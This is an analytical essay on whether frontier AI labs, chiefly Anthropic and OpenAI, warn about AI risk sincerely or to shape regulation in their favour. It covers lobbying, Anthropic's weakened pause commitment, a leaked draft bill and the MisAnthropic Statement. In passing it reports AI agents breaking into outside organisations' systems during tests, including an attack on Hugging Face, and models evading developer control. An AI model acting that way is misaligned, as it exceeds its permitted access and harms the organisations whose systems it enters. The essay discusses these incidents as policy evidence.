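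A lab can face this charge and the charge of weak safety commitment at the same time, since describing a break-in as a sign of a powerful new intelligence may draw attention away from the poor design of the lab's test. In October, Mensch told the radio station France Inter that the recent incidents came from poor design and supervision, that AI "is still software" and that its operators can disconnect it. He added that some large companies may have an incentive to stress the risks because this could limit competition, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026).

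California's lawsuit and Robinson's essay give some support to the charge of negligence, at least against OpenAI. The claim that the debate is a cover is weaker, because the labs themselves published much of the embarrassing evidence. OpenAI issued reports on the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic described three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during a test.

Mensch also conceded to CNBC that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", which is close to the labs' own warning. An operator can disconnect a misbehaving agent only after noticing it. If somebody else is running a downloaded copy of an open model, its developer can't disconnect it, which is awkward for Mensch because his company promotes open models.

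Mensch's views have been fairly steady. In late 2023, when the European Union was considering rules for the general-purpose models underneath AI products, he compared them to the programming language C, which nobody regulates just because people can write malware in it. He wanted strict safety law for the finished products instead, and said that voluntary commitments had little value, according to FrenchWeb's *Arthur MENSCH, CEO de MISTRAL.AI répond à la polémique sur la réglementation*. About six months later, Mistral signed the voluntary commitments at Seoul.

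In February 2026 Mensch dismissed Altman's and Amodei's warnings as mostly a calculated distraction. He said the real danger was AI's power over how people think and vote, and that a few American companies held that power. By the reasoning of the four steps, this warning should be strategic too, since one remedy is to buy European models, which Mistral sells. By that October the company had announced that it was raising €3 billion, and it had no plans to slow down. Mistral's commercial interest doesn't make Mensch insincere or wrong about the concentration of power, and the same reasoning applies to Anthropic and its warnings.

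### A licence to slow down together

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked the labs to slow down together. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on how much they produce, and an agreement on how fast to improve their products looks similar. He therefore wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded within days. He said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers, and said "everyone should be deeply suspicious". According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson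 doesn't sell AI, and his job is to look for deals like this, but he also serves a president who doesn't want new AI rules. The administration later called the companies' bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Ferguson's worry about combining an exemption with a barrier to entry makes economic sense. If the leading labs stop racing each other but anyone may enter the market, newcomers will catch up. If rules keep newcomers out but the leaders still compete, customers get some of the benefit. With both, the leaders could ease off without losing their lead.

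Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. If the leading developers stopped for six months while everyone else continued at the same speed, they would lose their lead. (This may overstate the loss, since followers learn partly by copying leaders.) Accepting a pause that bound only them would therefore be evidence of sincerity, because it would hurt their position. A pause that bound everyone would protect that position, but a person who feared the technology would also want one, because the danger of a model doesn't depend on who builds it.

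Sacks made this point in a 13 September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprinted. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since the two of them were the frontier and should stop pretending to need anyone's permission. If they insisted on their preferred rules first, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

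The challenge is fair, but either lab would hesitate to slow down without knowing that the other would, and a formal agreement would risk an antitrust suit unless they had a waiver. But Anthropic's case for a waiver is weaker than it looks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that his company, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver to discuss it. His view carries some weight because OpenAI would also have gained from a waiver. Antitrust experts also said that existing law already allows some coordination to prevent catastrophes. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind a waiver, though Cohere competes with those companies.

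OpenAI then did some of what Sacks had asked. It paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model did not meet its safety standards. But Sacks had already written that slowing down was "simply good business", because a damaging cyberattack would expose the labs to enormous claims and customers want models that behave predictably. If the labs have selfish reasons both to slow down and to refuse, outsiders cannot infer their motives from either choice.

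### Lobbying, bills and lost sales

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying the federal government, about three times as much as a year before, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, about twice as much. *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean site iNews24, cites these figures from the Financial Times. The sums are small for companies of this size. At the rate of sales Anthropic had reached by March, it spent about 0.04% of its revenue on lobbying.

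Totals like these don't show what the lobbyists asked for. The Financial Times judged that both companies wanted to gain influence over the rules and to prevent excessive regulation, and only the first aim fits the claim that labs want more regulation. The labs' positions on particular measures are more informative.

| Position | Effect on rivals | Would a capture strategy predict it? |
|---|---|---|
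| Anthropic opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation | Leaves other AI companies open to state rules | Yes |
| Anthropic, by its own account, withheld support for SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest labs | Spares start-ups | No |
| Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed | Could fall hardest on open-weight developers near the frontier | Yes |
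| Anthropic wants tighter export controls on advanced chips | Slows Chinese labs | Yes |
| OpenAI signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models | Helps open-weight rivals | No |
| OpenAI endorsed national safety rules and four California bills | Depends on the details | Unclear |

A sincere lab could take all of these positions, so the three marked "Yes" are weak evidence of strategy. The two marked "No" are more useful. A company trying to crush start-ups would have wanted SB 53 to cover them, and Amodei cited the law's exemption for start-ups in October 2025 when he answered what he called "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies. The exemption doesn't rule out that Anthropic sought an advantage over other large labs, but most of them also had safety frameworks by then.

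Open-weight models are a harder case for Anthropic. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led the letter that OpenAI signed within days of its publication. More than 270 companies eventually joined, but Anthropic did not, and critics concluded that it wanted restrictions to protect its business. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, Amodei answered that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called for the chip controls and safety tests in the table, and for action against industrial-scale distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model.

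Amodei's test would formally treat open and closed models alike, but a closed lab that failed it could add filters to its service, while an open developer would have to build the protection into the model and hope that users didn't remove it. All three of Amodei's proposals would also help Anthropic commercially. But the letter's organisers had commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models.

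OpenAI endorsed the California bills in an essay by Lehane on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The essay was titled "The AI Policy Window Is Open. We Need to Act", and its last section was headed "Use the window", according to *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a Malone News blog post that accuses the labs of seeking regulatory capture. Lehane was plainly taking advantage of public alarm, but campaigners routinely do this for causes they believe in, so his timing is little evidence of whether OpenAI believes its warnings.

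The charge of self-interest would be harder to sustain if the warnings reduced the labs' sales, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do. Anthropic's sales grew quickly while its executives were predicting disaster, so the warnings can't have frightened away many business customers. The largest loss it reports, the billions it attributes to the Pentagon's blacklisting, came from refusing two military uses. That loss shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for some principles, but not that it believes AI could cause human extinction.

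Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview is more relevant, because giving access only to selected partners at first cost it sales. But Alberto notes that the company kept showing off the model's scores and planned a wider release once OpenAI had better public models. OpenAI's cancelled release is a clearer sacrifice, although releasing a model that misbehaved could have cost it more.

### Why a sincere lab can also profit

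Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, addressed Sacks's charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (October 2025). He concluded from "many years of experience in weighing corporate BS" that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and described a real disagreement about the technology. Sacks expected gradual progress, with AI needing human supervision for most tasks for the foreseeable future. Clark, who worked near some of the leading researchers, thought AI might learn to improve itself, and wrote that the technology was "more akin to something grown than something made".

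Albergotti's judgment of character is useful but hard for others to check. Older private records are better evidence. In a 2015 email, before OpenAI existed, Altman asked Musk whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. The email shows that Altman was worried before OpenAI had a market to defend, though it can't show that he still worries as much or that he never exaggerates.

Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point in September 2026, saying that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. This is a decent answer to people who think Anthropic invented the danger to help its share sale, but a weaker one to Sacks, who thinks the company has wanted favourable rules all along. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to the pause in training and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". A pause costs money, so it is better evidence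 than a statement, but it came after OpenAI's agents had done damage.

Erickson sees the funding of AI warnings as evidence of a scheme. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, and both have funded groups that warn about AI. Coxon once held a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation. But a rich person who feared AI early might well have backed both a lab that promised to be careful and the groups that would watch it. The overlap better supports Sacks's objection to METR, which he says is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Amodei suggested METR as the kind of outside evaluator that should work inside the labs. If Sacks is right, the labs could add a second evaluator with different funders.

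Two outside critics think the labs' motives are mixed. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". But he also said that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable and that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, called the timing of their request to slow down "very suspicious", since cheap Chinese models were undercutting them. She thinks they have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety".

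This mixture doesn't require anybody to lie. People who fear AI founded Anthropic and hired others who shared the fear, so the company will probably warn about AI whether or not the warnings are profitable. Its executives must choose among many remedies, such as audits, chip controls, liability or stopping work altogether. They may sincerely come to prefer the ones that hurt their company least, because their lawyers and investors don't argue against those. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely concerned, but he calls its mission hypocritical because a safety-minded company that builds AI makes it look acceptable for anyone to build it.

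American meatpacking shows that a danger can be real even when the biggest companies profit from its regulation. In the late nineteenth century, European countries restricted American meat over sanitary concerns. As Malone News recounts, the large packers supported federal inspection from 1891 because it reopened those markets. In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public, they accepted wider inspection and successfully argued that the Treasury should pay for it. Smaller competitors then had to meet the federal requirements too. The blog cites this as a precedent for regulatory capture in AI. It is a good precedent, but the Europeans' concerns about the meat were real.

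The packers got their advantage from the details of the law, and companies that understand a technology are well placed to shape such details. *AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026) collected opinions on how much say AI companies should have. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, said that they should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replied that governments know too little about AI to write workable rules without the companies' help. Nathan Leamer also wanted the industry to take part. His group has ties to Leading the Future, a political fund that promotes AI.

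## The MisAnthropic Statement, claim by claim

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published a statement attacking Anthropic. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed it, according to The National. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* is three sentences long, with a short introduction. It claims that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first", that the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", that it has "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and that it "is not a safe AI company". The introduction concedes that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic for using a reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions.

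CAIS gave its reasons in a separate announcement, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Most of the reasons concern documents that anyone can read.

### Warning about self-improvement while building it

Anthropic's share-offering document warns that models which help to build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. It also describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which may give the company an advantage over competitors, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* Mowshowitz called this cycle the core of the business plan, and noted that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the cycle fails. Mint reported that Claude was already responsible for more than 90% of the company's code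 contributions in September.

The facts are hardly in dispute, but Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, went beyond them when he told reporters that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but are "pedal to the metal" in private, "boasting to prospective investors". Anthropic put both the warning and the sales pitch in its prospectus, which is a public document, so it is hard to accuse the company of hiding either. Having published the warning, Anthropic also can't claim to be unaware of the danger.

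The words "races to build it first" are more open to argument. Two months earlier, Amodei had asked all the labs to slow down together. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators into the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Whether it is hypocritical for a company to keep racing while wanting the race to end depends on whether stopping alone would do any good.

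The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* pointed out a related tension between two of Anthropic's claims, that it has to make AI more powerful to make it safer and that more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously. Both could be true, since some safety research needs advanced models. But an investor who didn't care about safety would want Anthropic to do much the same work.

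### The change to the pause commitment

"Weakened" is a fair description of the change to Anthropic's safety policy. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) explains that Anthropic might have had to stop while its competitors carried on. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic promises a delay only for as long as it believes it has "a significant lead". If the safeguards aren't ready and a rival is level with Anthropic, the new promise doesn't require the pause that the old policy did. Anthropic also decides for itself how large its lead is.

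Anthropic's reason was that if it alone kept such commitments, it would fall behind other developers and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety reported this in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* in early 2026, and objected that looser commitments speed up development, which gives every lab a reason to loosen its commitments further.

Two equally advanced labs without adequate safeguards would both have to stop if they shared the old policy, but neither would under the new one, because neither has a lead. CAIS is right about this case. But if only one lab had the old policy, it would stop and the other would get ahead, which is what Anthropic feared. The new policy protects Anthropic from being the only lab to pause, but it is least likely to require a pause when competition is closest.

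The word "quietly" is much harder to defend. Anthropic published the new policy, and Axios covered it within about a week. CAIS itself reported the change under the heading *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*. Heidy Khlaaf even saw the change as advertising, calling it "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition*.

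The word "quietly" fits Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" slightly better. The company wrote it to satisfy the law, and critics say it has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Few people would notice the omission unless they compared the framework with the full RSP. Labs that never made a strong promise to pause have mostly escaped this sort of criticism, as the hypocrisy experiments described earlier would predict.

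### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft law on frontier AI. The draft would require labs to test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports, protect whistleblowers and submit to independent evaluators. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

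The controversial part of the bill was the government's power to stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters account, reported that the government could use this power only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported that the bill would also override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports.

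*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the reactions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, thought the bill would leave people less protected from catastrophe than existing law does. It seemed to prevent states from suspending a dangerous model, he wrote, while setting an "absurdly high bar" for the federal government. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

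Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said other labs had not offered as much. He also liked its rules giving auditors continuing access to information. But he found it weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill House members had introduced that summer. He criticised its lack of government licensing for auditors, arguing that without licences, auditors would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

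Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to four criticisms. Mowshowitz printed the reply with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

| Criticism of the draft | Cimino's answer | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| It overrides state law | Any override should be narrow and buy a stronger national standard; Anthropic will revise the text | The standard on offer was not strong |
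| It makes models too hard to block | Courts should act fast in an emergency, but the power needs protection against abuse | Some AI accidents can't be undone, so the order should come first and the argument afterwards |
| The thresholds are too high | They come from California law, and it is probably time to look at them again | The attack on Hugging Face would not have met them |
| It ignores the summer's incidents | It covers models used inside a lab, and makes labs report break-outs that reach outside systems | Anthropic could have asked for much more by October |

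Mowshowitz conceded that a power to halt internal use was a big improvement. Cimino conceded that the draft needed work. His concession is to his credit, but it also supports the critics who said Anthropic should not have circulated the draft in that state.

The best evidence against Anthropic is its own earlier position. In June it asked Congress not to override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the one it was then proposing. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, said the October draft was weaker than the June proposal, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have overridden state law. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* said the override contradicted another June statement, that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". That is a contradiction only if the proposed law is weak, so the dispute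 depends on Bores's comparison.

If the draft was self-serving, it was mainly because it would have protected all the large labs, including Anthropic, from governments. Unlike the strategy of raising rivals' costs described earlier, it would have done little to hurt Anthropic's rivals in particular, because OpenAI and Google would have had the same protection from state laws and federal orders. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of letting the executive branch stop it at short notice.

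Anthropic has some reason to fear a broad shutdown power. The Trump administration blacklisted it in February, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock noted that a president who disliked a particular lab could easily abuse such a power. Limiting it can be sensible even if the limit serves Anthropic, but that doesn't show the limit should be as tight as this one.

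The rest of Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. It lobbied against a federal override of state AI laws, which angered White House officials, according to sources in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Its June 2026 proposal included fines tied to global revenue, and would have covered only labs that passed one threshold for computing power and another for spending or sales. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* observed that Anthropic itself met these thresholds. Anthropic also supported a Massachusetts safety bill that Encode favoured and OpenAI objected to, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

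CAIS alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. The amendments Anthropic requested to each bill would show how accurate each claim is. Based on the October draft alone, "self-serving" reasonably describes the shutdown and state-law clauses, but not the testing requirements.

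### What "not a safe AI company" means

The statement doesn't describe what a safe AI company would be. Exame noted that the statement criticises Anthropic's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. The statement contains no figures on how often Claude misbehaves and doesn't compare Claude with ChatGPT or Grok.

The sentence would be weak as a claim that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. Tegmark's own institute has ranked Anthropic above them in a safety index, and the statement gives no reason to reverse that order. But most of the safety campaigners who signed it probably mean that no company can be safe while racing towards self-improving AI it doesn't know how to control. Anthropic's own warnings support that claim. It also implies that no frontier lab is a safe AI company, though, so the sentence is more an objection to Anthropic's advertising than a finding about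 Anthropic.

In CAIS's press release, Hendrycks made the objection about advertising explicitly, arguing that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments. This is a good point about trust, but it leaves open whether Anthropic became more dangerous in February 2026 or only more honest about what it would do under pressure.

The statement's last phrase, about amassing power "in the name of the greater good", concerns motives. Two months earlier, Hendrycks (2026) had criticised these at greater length in *Suicidal Compassion*, claiming that utilitarians at AI companies, who want the greatest total happiness, imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Some people at the labs may hold this view, but to show that it guides Anthropic, he would need evidence from the company's decisions. Ordinary commercial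 caution more easily explains the draft bill and the prospectus.

### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Anthropic's main defence, which predates all of these disputes, is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for a careful company to be among those building it than to leave the work to others. This argument depends on several premises, and refuting any one of them would defeat it.

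It assumes that somebody will build the technology whatever Anthropic does. This is plausible while at least four other rich companies are trying. Jacob Coxon attacked this reasoning when he resigned (Fortune, 2026). Each company continues because it expects the others to, so their shared belief helps make the assumption true. Amodei's call for a joint slowdown is also in tension with the assumption, because the call would be pointless if nothing could change the pace. He can consistently say that the labs could change the pace together even though no single lab can. But then Anthropic has a duty to push for a joint agreement as hard as it pushes for better models.

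The argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would take its place. Its refusals and delays are some evidence of this, but it also has to stay careful, and shareholders may want it to be less so. Anthropic's governance is meant to address that risk. An independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, and by Mowshowitz's account the founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company indefinitely. Together with employees, the founders can overrule the trust. This structure protects Anthropic from impatient investors but does little to restrain its founders, which gives some support to the statement's complaint about power.

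A further premise is that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to do any good. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a lab can build AI responsibly and others feel pressure to match it. He says he has repeatedly learned that this works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. The other labs' safety frameworks came after Anthropic's, which fits his account.

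But pressure can also lower safety standards. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it warned that without the law's transparency rules, competition could increasingly tempt labs to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. Within five months of the law passing, Anthropic had weakened its own pause commitment for competitive reasons. Rivals that want to drop a promise can now cite Anthropic, the lab with the strongest reputation, as a precedent.

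Finally, the argument holds only if Anthropic's presence does no more harm than its care does good. In a debate that Albergotti described, the commentator Liron Shapira accused Anthropic of "tractability washing", or making a problem look more solvable than it is. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, defended Anthropic as well placed to handle the problem, but also thought it "would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence. Someone can accept Anthropic's argument and still favour stopping everybody, because the argument only compares Anthropic with a worse lab.

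A small calculation shows where people part ways. Let *s* be how much Anthropic's presence raises the chance that a careful lab, and not a careless one, builds superintelligence first. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a careless lab does, and *c* the risk if a careful one does. Let *i* be the risk that Anthropic removes by influencing other labs, and *d* the risk it adds by speeding up the race. Anthropic makes the world safer if

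s × (r − c) + i > d

Suppose that *s* is 30%, *r* is 20%, *c* is 15% and *i* is one percentage point. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The left side comes to 2.5 percentage points, so Anthropic does good if the faster race adds two points and harm if it adds three. People who agree with Nate Soares that anyone's superintelligence would kill us all think *r* and *c* are practically equal. For them, the first term is close to zero, and Anthropic's carefulness hardly matters. People who think both risks are tiny won't care much about any of this and may just want the better product.

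### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

Calvin put the general case against Anthropic to Amodei in October, weeks before the statement. He asked what Anthropic even is and listed nine things the company had done in the past year. Mowshowitz reproduced the list and Amodei's answer.

Four of Calvin's items were about the race: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work. Two more were the RSP change and the weaker compliance framework. The remaining three were the draft bill, the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter telling Congress that Claude's break-ins at outside organisations were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

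Amodei thanked Calvin and agreed that some of the examples were mistakes. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thought the letter, the remark and the bill could have been handled better, defended the two policy documents as necessary for flexibility, and called the four items about the race ordinary business that predated his call to slow down.

That last answer concedes what the MisAnthropic signatories object to, that building towards self-improving AI has become Anthropic's ordinary business. It is also a little odd to excuse spending on the race because the spending came before "We Must Pace the Frontier", when Anthropic had been warning about the danger for years.

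Amodei then gave a list of his own, of decisions that he said had helped safety and cost Anthropic commercially:

- Anthropic backed SB 53 and other state laws when AI regulation was politically unpopular.
- Its filters against biological weapons also block legitimate work, and competitors advertise that theirs are more permissive.
- It had models of the Mythos class in February but did not release them generally until June, which he said probably sacrificed much of a lead of several months.
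- He argued in June for a government power to block model releases, and critics attacked him for it.
- It publicly refused the Pentagon in February.
- It supports export controls on chips, against the wishes of partners on whom it depends.
- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those operating through other countries.
- It publishes long and detailed reports on the risks of its models.

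The filters are the easiest of these to verify. Amodei says biologists joke about how restrictive they are, and any biologist with an account can try them. A cynical company would have loosened them, because medical researchers are valuable customers. The Mythos delay is harder to judge because it also brought Anthropic publicity. Amodei's June campaign is as consistent with an attempt at regulatory capture as with sincerity. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted at the time that people would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

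Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions had substantial downsides for Anthropic and denied that they were nefarious schemes, though he thought other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases. Together, the decisions are good evidence against the charge of bad faith, because a company that didn't care about safety would be unlikely to annoy its customers, its suppliers and the president in the same year.

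But Amodei also claimed that his list "far outweigh[s]" Calvin's, and the two lists can't really be weighed against each other. Strict filters reduce the danger of bioweapons, but not the danger that a model helps to build a successor nobody can control. Someone who thinks self-improvement is by far the largest danger could accept every item on Amodei's list and still sign the statement.

He does not seem to mind being attacked. He told Calvin that companies of Anthropic's size ought to face harsh criticism "basically every day". In late November he replied at length on X to a newer accusation, that Anthropic's plan is "Handoverism", or building superintelligence and ending up handing power over to it. Mowshowitz, who mentioned the reply in his Thanksgiving post, thinks the accusers give Anthropic too much credit, because he believes it has no plan at all. That dispute is about what happens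 after a lab builds superintelligence, which the MisAnthropic Statement mentions only in its phrase about AI escaping human control.

### Who signed, and why they agree

The signatories include two Nobel laureates (the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow), the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the psychologist Steven Pinker and a former prime minister of Nepal. Few of them work on AI safety. Their signatures show that the complaint has spread beyond the field, but achievement in other fields doesn't help someone judge a pause commitment.

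Other signatories know the subject well and have opposed Anthropic's strategy for years. They include Soares, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, and the leaders of several PauseAI organisations. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, and Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, also signed. The Irreplaceable Education Fund had sued Anthropic and four other labs six days earlier. Nobody on the list gives Anthropic as a present or former employer, so it adds no inside information. The 80 signatories were mostly judging the same public documents, such as the prospectus, so their judgments are not independent evidence.

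The surprising signatories are the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Their best-known advocate, Guillaume Verdon, signed alongside people who want to ban superintelligence. So did George Hotz, who runs the AI company tiny corp, and Joseph Jacks, an investor in open-source software. Hendrycks said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that convinces itself its dominance is the greater good.

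Agreement between people with opposed interests is usually strong evidence, but it is weaker here because they can agree with the same words for opposite reasons. "Self-serving regulation" could mean rules so strict that they crush open-source developers, or rules so weak that they let Anthropic do as it likes. Verdon and Soares can both object to Anthropic's lobbying without agreeing on any amendment to its bill. The statement calls for people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power but does not propose a law that would stop it.

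Two signatories have links with xAI, a competitor. Igor Babuschkin co-founded it but left in August 2025 and started an AI safety fund, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). The statement now lists him as chief executive of another company, River AI. Hendrycks became xAI's safety adviser in 2023 and defended its testing of Grok 4 in July 2025. His entry lists only his job at CAIS. Because he organised a campaign against one lab, he should also disclose whether he still advises another.

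If he does still advise xAI, that would not change the wording of the RSP. Readers also could not infer much about his motives from it, because xAI's owner, SpaceX, has a large interest in Anthropic's success. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX's AI business by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity.

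Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. A response from opponents of regulation, Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, described the dispute as a quarrel between people who want Anthropic to control AI and people who want to stop AI altogether, both of whom, it said, want to take power away from the public. It cited MIRI's proposal to gather AI chips in declared, monitored facilities and a ControlAI founder's idea of a single international project with exclusive rights to the most critical research.

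Dossier has a point about some signatories. If only one body were allowed to build advanced AI, that would concentrate power more than any share sale could, and people who denounce Anthropic for seeking power should explain who would restrain that body. But the charge hardly fits Verdon or Hotz, who want neither arrangement. It also doesn't address the statement's claims about the RSP or the draft bill.

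### The share sale and the critics' money

The offering raised $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, Mint reported. It beat the $75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June. The valuation was below the $2 trillion that Reuters had discussed in October, but slightly above Exame's estimate of about $1.4 trillion at the top of the expected price range. Tegmark had urged people to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". There is little sign that they did. The statement appeared a day before trading, after most large investors would have placed their orders, so it was better timed to get press coverage than to change the price.

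The sale also gives Anthropic's founders and staff a great deal of money, some of which they may give away. This is relevant to the claim that some groups did not sign because they feared losing funding. Tallinn and Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, have also funded groups that warn about AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, it would be worth around $75 billion at the offering price. A small nonprofit that hopes for a grant from any of these sources has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody has threatened it.

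The claim is plausible but hard to check, because a group that kept quiet to protect its funding would have the same reason not to admit it. A group's absence from the list does not prove the claim, since it may have disagreed with the statement or thought the name was silly. The number of safety organisations that did sign suggests that any such pressure is far from total. Better evidence would be a funder's letter, a grant that ended soon after a group criticised Anthropic, or an anonymous survey of the groups that CAIS approached. Groups could help by publishing how much of their money comes from Anthropic's investors and employees, so that readers can take this into account when a group praises Anthropic or stays silent.

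## Do the charges match measured safety practice?

The MisAnthropic Statement called Anthropic unsafe without measuring anything. Several outside groups try to measure what the labs do by asking the same questions about every company and scoring the answers. Their results can help show whether the labs that attract the most accusations also have the worst safety practices.

### The AI Safety Index

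The best-known scorecard comes from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July 2026 and grades nine companies in six domains:

- risk assessment, or how well a company tests its main models for dangerous abilities and whether it lets outsiders test them
- current harms, which covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and known incidents
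- safety frameworks
- existential safety, or whether the company has a plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing, which includes the company's stance on regulation

The institute's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, news reports and a survey of each company. Seven reviewers, most of them professors, then grade the domains they know from A+ to F. They grade against absolute standards, so in principle all nine companies could get an A. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. An A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

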